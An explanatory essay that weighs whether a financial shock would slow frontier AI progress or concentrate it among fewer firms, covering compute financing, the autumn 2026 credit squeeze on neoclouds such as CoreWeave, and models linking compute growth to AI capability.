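# Whether a financial shock would slow frontier AI progress or only consolidate it

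## What are the two views, and how is frontier AI paid for?

A frontier developer is a company whose best models are the most capable available at the time, or close to it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. Their main expense is computing power, or compute. They use training compute to develop models, which includes experiments as well as final training runs, and inference compute to run finished models for users. Both require data centers full of specialized chips, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic want more data centers than their customers' payments will cover. Lenders, shareholders and a few very large technology companies provide the rest of the money.

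A financial shock is a sudden fall in the money available to AI companies, whether from lenders, shareholders or customers. Most people who have considered such a shock expect one of two results. The slowdown view is that it would slow the growth of compute and therefore of AI capability. The consolidation view is that it would leave fewer developers, but the survivors would keep scaling (building models with ever more compute). Much of the disagreement is about who pays whom in the AI industry.

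### From investor to chipmaker

In February 2026, the Singaporean fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue led a group that paid Anthropic $30 billion for new shares, valuing the company at $380 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The investment was equity, so the group got about 8 percent of the company and Anthropic never has to pay the money back.

A developer soon spends most of the money it raises on compute. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about two dollars on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a year later this had fallen to 55 cents, on revenue of $16.3 billion. Anthropic still depended on its investors, however, because its losses were still growing in the autumn, as *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports.

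The payment goes to either a hyperscaler or a neocloud. Hyperscalers are the largest owners of data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rent out AI chips and often borrow to buy them. Both have to buy hardware, which counts as capital spending, meaning money spent on long-lived assets such as chips and data centers. Capital spending doesn't include running costs such as electricity.

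The money ends up with a chipmaker, usually Nvidia. In one quarter, reported in November 2026, Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data centers. According to Tunguz (2026), *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, hyperscalers paid $60.1 billion of this, and neoclouds and AI developers paid the other $47.5 billion. Hyperscalers also design their own chips to replace Nvidia's, so some of the money goes elsewhere.

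Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital spending, and it is a quick way to see which companies need outside money. CoreWeave's was negative $7.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). The company covers much of that gap with debt, which it must repay with interest however well its chips sell. Interest came to $846 million, nearly a quarter of its $3.66 billion in revenue. Customers have also started to provide some of the financing. They paid CoreWeave $2.1 billion in advance, and it expects about $9 billion in prepayments.

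Global Data Center Hub contrasts this with Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which it says pay for data centers out of operating cash. These hyperscalers have far more cash of their own than a neocloud, but they now also raise outside money. Google, for example, announced plans in mid-2026 to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

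Some of the debt sits in separate companies set up for a single deal. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes one that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging in mid-2026. The new company would borrow roughly $36 billion, buy Google's chips with it, and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, would support their resale value for the senior lenders. Such support is called a backstop, which is another party's promise, or strong incentive, to supply money or buy capacity if a company runs short.

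### The promises behind the payments

Developers also promise to buy computing power for years ahead, which lets cloud companies borrow, build and order chips. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) adds up the signed contracts at face value, including some that state only a maximum, and attributes $730.4 billion to OpenAI and $671.5 billion to Anthropic. Oracle and Microsoft each hold about $300 billion of the contracts as suppliers, and Amazon holds $248 billion. All of Oracle's share comes from OpenAI, so it depends on OpenAI's ability to keep raising or earning money.

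More is known about how firm Anthropic's promises are than OpenAI's, because Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. It owes Google minimum payments of $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity, though it pays only as the suppliers deliver (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It can leave those contracts if a supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. OpenAI has made no such filing, and the cancellation terms for most of its contracts are not public.

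Including leases, Anthropic's obligations total $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the part due in the twelve months after September 2026 at $70.7 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. Unless sales keep growing, the coming year's obligations would exceed its revenue, leaving nothing for salaries.

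Some suppliers also invest in the AI companies that buy from them. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through notes that convert into shares. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, citing Amazon's quarterly report, notes that Amazon also offers Anthropic a credit line that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute. Critics call such arrangements circular. They matter here because a supplier with a stake in its customer has a reason to rescue that customer, and perhaps to take it over.

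### Three kinds of shock

The first company to suffer depends on which source of money dries up.

If lenders withdraw while customers stay, neoclouds are affected first, because they need new loans to buy the chips their customers have already reserved. Their data centers open late or not at all, and the developers counting on them have to wait. Chipmakers are affected next. Nvidia has itself helped finance these buyers, and Tunguz reports that it has tightened its terms. The share of its data center sales going to neoclouds and developers fell slightly in one quarter, from 45.3 to 44.1 percent.

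A fall in share prices works differently because it affects companies that rely on selling new shares, meaning loss-making developers and, even more, startups with no revenue. Had investors valued Anthropic at half as much in February, it would have had to sell about 16 percent of the company to raise the same $30 billion. A hyperscaler whose share price halves still has the same customers. Nvidia's shares fell by 60 percent in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, but the AI boom went ahead.

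If customers buy less, the developers are hit first. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic has committed to years of spending while its customers can leave at any time. The cloud companies that are owed this spending would be hit next. Share prices already follow this pattern. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that on October 8, 2026, CoreWeave fell 8 percent, Oracle 6 percent and Nvidia 3 percent during the day, after a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was near $50 billion and not the $70 billion investors had heard. No customers had left; the gap came from a difference in how companies count sales through cloud partners. A real fall in demand would probably bring on the other two shocks as well, since lenders and shareholders are both relying on those customers.

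### The slowdown view

A reader's reply to Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, states the slowdown view clearly. Todd's *AI stocks could crash* (2024) had argued that a crash could modestly delay very advanced AI by cutting off investment. The reader thought this understated the effect. They argued that AI progress depends on exponential growth in compute and in the quality of algorithms, which in turn depends on exponential growth in investment and in the number of people joining the field, so a bust that interrupted the growth in investment would slow AI progress too. The reader contrasted this with the iPhone, where money was not the limit on progress, since Apple held more than $250 billion of cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it.

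*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) quantifies a similar idea. It measures progress by the time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while the compute used for research and training also grew at a steady rate. In the model, the two growth rates are proportional, so halving compute growth halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's own spending plans, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that agents able to do month-long tasks will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. A financial shock would be more abrupt than this gradual slowdown. The model assumes that better algorithms come from running more experiments, and it fails if AI systems can improve algorithms quickly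 without extra compute.

*AI in 2030*, by the research group Epoch AI, treats continued exponential growth to 2030 as likely, but lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons growth might depart from that trend.

In his reply to the reader, Todd accepted that a large and lasting fall in compute investment would slow AI a lot, but questioned whether a crash would cause one. He argued that share prices can collapse without investment falling much, because hyperscalers earn steady revenue from other businesses. Past spending has also locked in growth, so a cut today might not slow AI for a couple of years, by which time new advances could have drawn investors back. This second point persuaded the reader to back away from the idea of a downward spiral. Todd conceded that the argument about hyperscalers' revenue had weakened since he wrote the essay, because more of the spending now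 depended on debt.

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, goes further in *Bubble Politics*. He expects valuations to suffer, access to compute to tighten and hiring to get a little harder, but he thinks the core investment will survive because funding for the next few years is "mostly committed". However, Anthropic's $900.9 billion is money that Anthropic has committed to pay, and part of it will have to come from investors who have committed nothing, so such commitments protect progress only while someone can pay them.

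A contributor to the forum discussion *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change* separates two reasons to expect slower progress after a bust. A bust would leave less money for training models, and it might also be a sign that investors had learned something discouraging about the technology. Only the first is an effect of the shock. Todd says a 50 percent fall in AI shares might push back his forecast of transformative AI by a couple of years, but he may well be counting both.

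### The consolidation view

The most prominent recent statement of the consolidation view is *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), which Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, published that November. He warned that a bust like those of the railroad age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators acted first. Wheeler had told a panel in December 2025 that three companies already controlled two-thirds of AI compute, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025).

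Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, gives the strongest explanation of how a bust would consolidate AI development in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. After earlier busts, newcomers could use what the bankrupt builders left behind, because tracks, power plants and fiber last for decades. Kshirsagar puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years, so a new competitor could not build on a failed data center full of two-year-old chips. Only companies with large and continuous free cash flow could keep replacing their hardware, and he names Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. The argument depends heavily on that short lifespan. If older chips stay useful for longer, a bust would put cheap compute on the market and might help small developers. The argument also depends on the four companies' cash, which their AI spending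 is using up.

Others make a similar forecast for different reasons. The economics writer Grace Blakeley argues in *When the AI Bubble Bursts, Big Tech Will Be Scarier Than Ever* (2026) that the largest technology companies are organized well enough to profit from the concentration of power after a bust. The investor Ruchir Sharma expects rising interest rates in the bond market to trigger a bust. According to Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫* (2026), he foresees a mass shakeout among some 70,000 AI startups, with a few survivors carrying the technology forward.

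Little of this is about speed. Wheeler and Blakeley are worried about power, and a dominant company can absorb its rivals and then spend less because it has no competitors left. The consolidation view therefore also needs an argument that the surviving companies would keep scaling. AEI's *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* offers one, citing industries such as hard drives and cloud computing, where mergers often coincided with more research spending or better results.

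### Four possible outcomes

The two views answer separate questions. One is whether AI capability would grow more slowly than it would have without the shock, and the other is whether fewer frontier developers would remain. A shock could have both effects, only one, or neither.

| | Capability grows more slowly | Capability grows about as fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Fewer developers** | Weak developers fail or sell themselves, and the survivors also cut their compute | The survivors take over staff, customers and chips, and keep scaling |
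| **As many developers** | Every developer stays in business but trains with less compute, or gets it later | Share prices fall, and money for compute keeps coming |

The full consolidation view belongs in the top right cell. The slowdown view covers the whole left column, since it doesn't include a prediction about the number of companies, and Wheeler's warning covers the whole top row. The slowdown view and Wheeler's warning are compatible, and someone who holds both would expect the top left. Leicht belongs on the right, and probably at the bottom, because he doubts that a bust would hit the big developers hardest. The journalist Reed Albergotti is also on the right, since he argues in *Why the AI bubble fears are overblown* (2026) that money will not be what derails AI.

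The kind of shock affects the outcome. If lenders stop funding the neoclouds while Google and Microsoft still have cash and customers, the most likely move is toward the top right, with stronger companies picking up contracts and engineers cheaply. If customers buy less, the strong companies also lose AI revenue and much of their reason to keep spending, which pushes the outcome toward the left.

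## What happened when credit tightened in the autumn of 2026?

Companies around the world issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June 2026 but only $23 billion in September, a fall of about 80 percent, according to Financial Times figures in *Wall Street hits its limit on debt-fueled AI spending* (Mills, 2026). Customers kept buying, however, and Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly 50 percent in the third quarter. The autumn was therefore only a partial test of both views, because it covered a shock in which lenders pull back while customers keep spending.

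June had been an unusually good month to borrow. Applied Digital, a data center developer, sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds (bonds from companies with weak credit ratings) at 7 percent interest to fund a site for CoreWeave. Investors had demanded 10 percent on the same project six months earlier (Stan 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). Measuring from June makes the decline look larger than it was. Even so, September borrowing was less than half the 2026 average of about $54 billion a month.

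### The Oracle loans

Oracle was among the first large borrowers to run into trouble. In late 2025 a group of banks, including Santander and Jefferies, lent about $18 billion to build Project Jupiter, a data center campus in New Mexico where Oracle is to supply computing to OpenAI. The banks planned to sell much of the debt to other investors. By mid-September 2026 the sale had stalled, and the banks were quoting the loans at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reports in *硅谷巨头被曝180亿贷款危机，AI泡沫要破了？* (2026). At those prices, the full $18 billion was worth $1.6 to $2 billion less than face value.

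A bank that can't sell its old loans has less room to make new ones. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, confirmed in October that his bank was tightening credit. The head of technology lending at a large European bank said the bank was close to the limit of what it could lend to the sector (Ma, 2026, *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*).

Investors had a financial reason to avoid the loans because S&P had cut Oracle's credit rating in July to one step above junk. They also had reasons specific to the campus. Local groups objected to its effects on water and air, and New Mexico's land office refused an application for the gas pipeline that would have fueled its power plant. Salas (2026) reports in *Oracle cites 'force majeure' on Project Jupiter seeking protection from loan debt* that by September 25 Oracle had cited force majeure, a contract term that excuses a company from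 obligations when events outside its control interfere. The Oracle loans are therefore mixed evidence about credit, because a lender with complete faith in AI might still have avoided a campus with no gas supply.

### CoreWeave's bonds

AI shares and bonds fell around the world on October 7. CoreWeave lost more than a quarter of its market value in the five trading days to October 16. Bonds it had sold in June at a yield of 9.675 percent now yielded about 15 percent, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). The yield briefly passed 16 percent.

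A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and keeps it until the borrower repays it. For example, a bond that pays $10 a year for five years and then returns $100 yields 10 percent to a buyer who pays $100. If worried owners sell and the price falls to $80, the next buyer's $10 a year is 12.5 percent of the purchase price, and the $20 gain at repayment raises the yield to about 16 percent. CoreWeave's bond followed almost the same path, falling on October 20 to 79.25 cents on the dollar, a yield of 15.97 percent, as Burns (2026) reports in *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*.

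The lower price doesn't change the interest CoreWeave pays on bonds it has already sold, but it makes new borrowing more expensive, because few investors will lend to CoreWeave at 10 percent if they can buy its old bonds and earn 16. At 16 percent instead of 9.7, a new $1 billion bond would cost CoreWeave an extra $63 million a year in interest. A data center that would make money at the lower rate may lose money at the higher one, and then CoreWeave has no reason to build it.

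CoreWeave worried investors more than most borrowers did because it signs leases on data centers for 15 years or more but rents the computing out for shorter periods. If customers don't renew, it still owes the rent. It also had $35.6 billion of debt at the end of June. In late November, the price of insurance against a CoreWeave default implied a more than 70 percent chance of default within five years, Ehsan (2026) reports in *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan*. Such figures usually overstate the likelihood of default, because sellers of the insurance charge extra for taking the risk.

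### The failed listings

Selling shares was no easier for neoclouds. Firmus, an Australian neocloud backed by Nvidia, had sought a valuation above $30 billion. It began marketing its shares on October 6 and gave up within three days, citing a lack of investor demand.

Elice Group, which investors often call the South Korean CoreWeave, did list, but its shares fell more than 32 percent on their debut. Part of the fall was due to bad timing, because Elice had set its price on October 6, the day before the global selloff, at the top of its range and with orders for almost 400 times the shares on offer. CoreWeave's bonds dropped again on the news from Seoul, which was more significant than the fall itself. A portfolio manager told Burns that "a few weeks ago, these small, overseas events wouldn't have meant much".

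### Who could still raise money?

The strongest companies kept raising very large sums. By November 2, Microsoft had raised $25 billion in debt, and Elon Musk said SpaceX had closed $40 billion in debt financing. Meta planned to raise $95 billion by selling shares, and even Oracle planned to raise $20 billion from stocks and bonds. Meta seems to have felt some pressure. In its filing, it argued for raising money before "even more companies have absorbed available capital", and S&P had just lowered its credit outlook on Meta to negative.

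Musk claimed that lenders had almost entirely cut off companies without substantial revenue from businesses other than AI data centers (quoted in Feeley 2026, *Are the Neoclouds Done?*). He has an interest in saying so, because SpaceX has such revenue and many of its competitors don't. CoreWeave's borrowing suggests, more precisely, that a neocloud could still borrow if it had a rich customer.

On November 25, one of CoreWeave's ordinary bonds yielded 18 percent. The same day, news came out that banks were preparing a new loan to the company at about 7 percent. The loan's rate is lower because its lenders have more protection than bondholders, who have only CoreWeave's general promise to pay. The loan pays for chips that will serve Meta, and lenders can take those chips if CoreWeave defaults. Meta's contract supplies the income to repay the loan, which CoreWeave pays down in installments.

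CoreWeave completed the $4.35 billion loan in early December. Investors placed orders for more than $10 billion, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！* (2026), though EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) puts the orders at more than $8 billion. The interest rate was 3 percentage points above the benchmark, up from 2.25 points on a similar CoreWeave loan in March, so credit had become more expensive even for a loan backed by Meta's contract.

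A contract with a frontier developer supports less borrowing than one with a hyperscaler. One of CoreWeave's older loans covers 90 percent of the value of one class of customer contract and 75 percent of the next, and press reports identify the customers as Microsoft and OpenAI, respectively (Cape Fear Advisors, *CoreWeave*, 2026). A neocloud building for OpenAI therefore has to find more of the money elsewhere, which puts OpenAI at a disadvantage in a credit squeeze even if it isn't the borrower.

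Hyperscalers also kept spending. Ma reports that a handful of them expected to invest $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Debt paid for only about a third of AI capital spending, so lenders could slow these companies but not stop them.

Anthropic kept preparing what investors expected to be the largest initial share sale on record, but moved it from October to November. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by 高 in *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*, insiders attributed the delay partly to calls from the heads of the biggest AI companies for slower development. They didn't give tight credit as the reason.

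### Why did lenders pull back?

One explanation is that lenders had begun to doubt that AI would pay for itself. On October 14 the research firm Gartner estimated that AI providers would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn no more than $3.6 trillion in related revenue. The comparison is rough because it leaves out both the revenue that data centers will earn after 2030, which would narrow the gap, and the cost of electricity and staff, which would widen it. Gartner put the revenue that owners would need by the end of the decade to justify their investments at $8.5 trillion. The estimate came out after borrowing fell in September, so it can't have caused that fall, though it probably added to lenders' existing worries.

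Another explanation is that investors already held too much AI debt. Hyperscalers and data center developers had sold almost $368 billion of bonds by late October, more than six times as much as in the same period of 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in Wallstreetcn's *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录* (2026). Banks and funds limit how much they will lend to any one industry, however good its prospects. Credit strategists also complained that AI companies gave little warning before borrowing, as Baird-Remba (2026) reports in *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite*.

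If oversupply was the cause, borrowing should have recovered once investors had room for more or got a better rate. It did recover in November. By November 29, companies had issued $80 billion of AI-related debt that month, more than in any other month of the year except June. The total for 2026 reached $599 billion, against $226 billion in all of 2025, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元* (2026). A Federal Reserve measure with different coverage had already passed $680 billion by October, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). However, a difference in counting is unlikely to explain the rebound, because the September and November reports use almost the same figure for June ($113 billion and $115 billion).

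The calendar explains some of the recovery. A Morgan Stanley banker told Bloomberg that November is one of the busiest months for corporate borrowing. Many risky borrowers were also waiting for the US midterm elections on November 3, in which the AI buildout had become an issue. Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) reports that the neocloud Nebius took a 364-day loan from Citi in the meantime. Democrats won control of Congress, and MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026) predicted that the flow of funding would, at most, slow. The election could explain a quiet October, but it doesn't explain the September collapse well.

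Borrowing also became more expensive for companies outside AI. Oil prices were high, investors were selling French government bonds, and some US Treasury yields reached their highest level since 2002. In mid-October the average junk bond yielded 8.41 percent, an 18-month high, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave's High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). CoreWeave's bond yielded nearly 7 percentage points more than the average, so most of its difficulty borrowing was specific to the company.

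The evidence best fits an oversupply of debt combined with doubts about the weakest borrowers. Lenders ordered more than twice the available amount of a loan for Meta's chips, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had given up on AI. Bank of America's analysts said in late October that money was still plentiful for companies with good credit ratings and for projects with a supplier's backstop.

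### Did the squeeze reduce computing power?

Some construction did slow down. At least 47 large data center projects were delayed, withdrawn or refused by officials in 2026, according to a count by the data firm RegLayer cited in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026). Money was only one reason. More than 1,000 US communities tried to restrict AI infrastructure during the year, and utility regulators refused to connect projects that didn't bring their own power. In October, Microsoft pulled out of a British data center planned by the neocloud Nscale, at a site unlikely to get grid power until the 2030s.

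Frontier developers face a more direct threat because they have ordered compute from companies that still need to raise the money to build it. SB Energy, majority owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, has contracts worth $430 billion, mostly with OpenAI. It needs $174 billion to fulfill them, hasn't finished a single data center, and has paused its share listing. Nscale has a $45 billion deal with Anthropic, which Anthropic can cancel if a major project in West Virginia runs late. In August, Nscale was running about 25,000 of the nearly 500,000 advanced chips it had planned. If suppliers like these can't raise the money, OpenAI and Anthropic will have to wait for their compute or find a richer supplier.

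CoreWeave kept building, spending $14.5 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, nearly half of its total for the first nine months of the year. Its debt had grown to about $42.7 billion by early December. One of its bonds due in 2032 fell to 71.75 cents on the dollar in late November, then rose to 79.25 by December 3. Insurance against a CoreWeave default still cost more than twice as much as in June.

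The consolidation view predicts takeovers as well as tight credit, but by early December the evidence for takeovers was mostly forecasts. Gartner expects most neoclouds to lose their independence by 2030. *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, November 23, 2026) still treated a neocloud's collapse as a possible event for customers to plan for. One expert told Kulp that a failing neocloud's assets would be sold or come under new control rather than disappear. If so, a failure would mostly change who owns the existing chips, and the lost computing power would be in the data centers the neocloud never built.

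In December it was still too early to see any effect on AI capability. After borrowing, a company has to buy chips, install them and connect them to power before a developer can train anything on them, and training takes months more. If September's drop in borrowing mattered, the first sign would probably be data centers opening behind schedule in 2027. November's borrowing may already have made up for some of the delay.

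## How would a cut in spending slow AI progress?

AI spending buys chips and the data centers that house them. The new chips add to the compute already installed, which developers use for the experiments and training runs that produce more capable models. A cut in spending takes months or years to affect model capabilities, and the effect is weaker because chips from earlier years keep running.

### How long does each step take?

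Construction is the slowest step. A gigawatt-scale data center, which draws about as much power as a million American homes, takes 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If a lender refused to fund one in December 2026, the refusal would not reduce available compute until around the start of 2029.

Filling a building with chips is quicker than constructing it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the Apollo and Blackstone deal to buy Google's chips for Anthropic. Lenders committed $34.5 billion, which they pay out in about 16 stages over a little more than a year as the hardware arrives. They committed the money before credit tightened in the autumn, so the tightening shouldn't stop the deliveries. The essay concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That was reasonable given the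 deals already signed, but it assumed that lenders would keep signing new ones.

Research then adds some months. A developer tests ideas in experiments, trains a final model using the ones that worked, and prepares it for release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared companies' research spending with the models it produced by pairing each period's spending with the models released a quarter later.

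The total delay between a spending cut and slower AI progress depends on what a company cuts. If it gives up rented chips that it is already using, this could affect its next models within months. Canceling a chip order might take a year or more to have an effect, and canceling a data center might take two and a half years. Todd's estimate of a couple of years therefore fits canceled construction but is too long for a developer that runs out of cash.

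### How fast is compute growing?

Progress in AI comes from more calculations and from better use of each one. Physical compute is the number of calculations that chips perform. Algorithmic efficiency is how much a developer gets from each calculation, compared with the methods of an earlier year. If a new method matches an old model with a quarter of the calculations, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. Effective compute is the two multiplied together, so their growth multiplies too:

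growth in effective compute = growth in physical compute × growth in algorithmic efficiency

The physical compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, close to an earlier estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues. Together, these rates would make effective compute grow 17.5-fold a year, and physical compute would account for slightly more than half of that growth, counted in doublings. The efficiency estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold a year.

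The world's supply of AI chips has grown more slowly than the largest training runs. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Developers made up the difference by training for longer and linking more chips together. They also took a growing share of the chips. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that OpenAI's spending on compute is still growing 3-fold a year, and Anthropic's 4-fold.

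A developer can therefore increase its compute for a while by outbidding other users, even if the world's supply stops growing. Much of that supply is still used for things other than frontier AI. Google and Meta own roughly a third of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI doubts that their frontier labs use even half of it.

Better chips allow compute to grow even without more spending. A dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. If worldwide spending on chips stopped growing, the compute sold each quarter would still rise by about 49 percent a year, compared with 150 percent now. But performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips. If a shock came between two generations, better hardware would do little to offset the cut in spending.

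### What would a year of lower spending do?

Chips bought in earlier years still provide compute, so a fall in spending causes a smaller fall in the growth of compute. Suppose the industry spends 100, 184 and 339 on chips in three successive years, an increase of 84 percent each time. If one unit of money buys one unit of compute throughout, the industry owns 623 units after three years. The table shows three possibilities for the fourth year. Its last column instead assumes that chips improve, so that each unit of money buys 49 percent more compute than the year before.

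| Spending in year four | Units owned, same chips | Growth, same chips | Growth, better chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 84 percent, to 624 | 1,247 | 2.0 times | 2.8 times |
| Stays at 339 | 962 | 1.5 times | 2.0 times |
| Halves, to 170 | 793 | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |

Even if spending halves, the industry ends the year with more compute than it had at the start. With better chips, flat spending is enough to double the industry's compute.

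A long shock does more damage than a short one. If spending stays at 339, compute (with the same chips) grows by a factor of 1.5 in the first year, 1.35 in the second and 1.26 in the third, because the same purchase adds proportionally less as the stock grows. The example also assumes that no chips wear out. If they last three years, the upper end of Kshirsagar's range, the first year's 100 units retire in year four, and with halved spending compute grows by a factor of only about 1.1.

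### How much capability would that cost?

Whitfill and colleagues use two equations to get from compute to the time horizon, the length of task an AI agent can complete half the time:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used in final training runs, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experiment compute. In the first equation, the time horizon depends only on effective compute. The second gives the speed of algorithmic progress, which increases with experiment compute (λ) but decreases as efficiency rises, because ideas get harder to find (β). Within months, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If a developer stops increasing its experiment compute, its algorithms still improve, but each further gain takes longer than the last.

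More physical compute therefore speeds progress in two ways, through bigger training runs and through better algorithms. By the paper's figures, doubling effective compute lengthens the time horizon by about 37 percent, and doubling the compute for experiments eventually almost doubles algorithmic efficiency. If training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate, halving compute growth halves progress, which is the paper's rule.

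The delays are longer for harder goals because more of the progress toward them happens after spending growth slows. Under OpenAI's spending plans, the delay in reaching month-long tasks is four years if agents have to succeed half the time and seven years if they have to succeed 80 percent of the time. The plans date from September 2025 and the paper calls the scenario mainly illustrative, so the relative lengths of the delays are more useful than the dates.

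Two years of compute growth at half the usual rate would leave AI one year behind where it would otherwise have been. In the example above, a year of flat spending would delay progress by about four and a half months, and a year of halved spending by almost eight. Better chips would shorten those delays only slightly, to about four and seven months, because they would also have sped up progress without a shock. These estimates are rough, and they assume that developers keep the same share of compute for training and don't catch up later. If investors returned with more money than before, some of the delay would be temporary.

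### Do better algorithms need more compute?

The estimate depends heavily on the second equation, in which only experiments improve algorithms. If algorithms kept improving at 3.5 times a year regardless of compute, a shock would slow progress much less. Suppose growth in physical compute halves, so that a fivefold increase takes two years instead of one. Effective compute would then grow about 7.8 times a year if algorithmic progress were unaffected, but only 4.2 times if it slowed in proportion. Compared with the original 17.5 times, progress would be 28 percent slower in the first case and 50 percent slower in the second.

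Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their model on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models have nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. The time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation, or 95 percent after an adjustment for models whose size and training data were out of balance. Because the test held algorithms constant, it covers only the first equation and not what improves algorithms.

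The fit also flattened a little at the top, which could mean that each extra unit of compute yields less progress than the last. Allowing for this lengthens the forecast delays, and AI that can do week-long tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two.

An appendix to the paper comes closer to testing the second equation by adding human researchers, giving them two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic progress and compute one-third. Halving compute growth then slows growth in the time horizon by about 45 percent, slightly less than the original 50 percent. The change is small because OpenAI's staff has grown by a factor of only about 1.6 a year, much more slowly than its compute, so compute still accounts for most of the growth in research inputs. A shock would probably slow hiring too, which would bring the reduction back to near 50 percent.

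Developers' budgets also suggest that finding better algorithms takes compute. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for developing models in 2024, and about 90 percent of that went to work other than the final training of released models, mostly experiments and similar work. It would have little reason to spend so much on experiments if researchers could find good ideas with little compute.

Still, a developer short of compute would look for ways to make progress with less of it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, predicts that limits on compute would slow progress somewhat, though more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss. It also predicts that AI will take over much of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours. Such automation is the biggest threat to the assumption. According to Epoch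 AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. If agents replace scarce researchers, the supply of research labor could grow much faster than 1.6 times a year. But agents also need compute, so a shortage would limit how many a developer could use.

The compute assumption is probably closer to the truth than its opposite, at least for now. Halving compute growth would most likely slow progress by between 28 and 50 percent, and closer to 50 unless AI agents make research much less dependent on large experiments.

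### Which compute would developers cut?

The calculations so far assume that all uses of compute shrink together. A developer short of money would choose which uses to cut, and its choice could reduce or worsen the slowdown.

OpenAI split its compute about evenly between training and inference in 2025, after giving training the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Based on press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, or about 60 percent on training.

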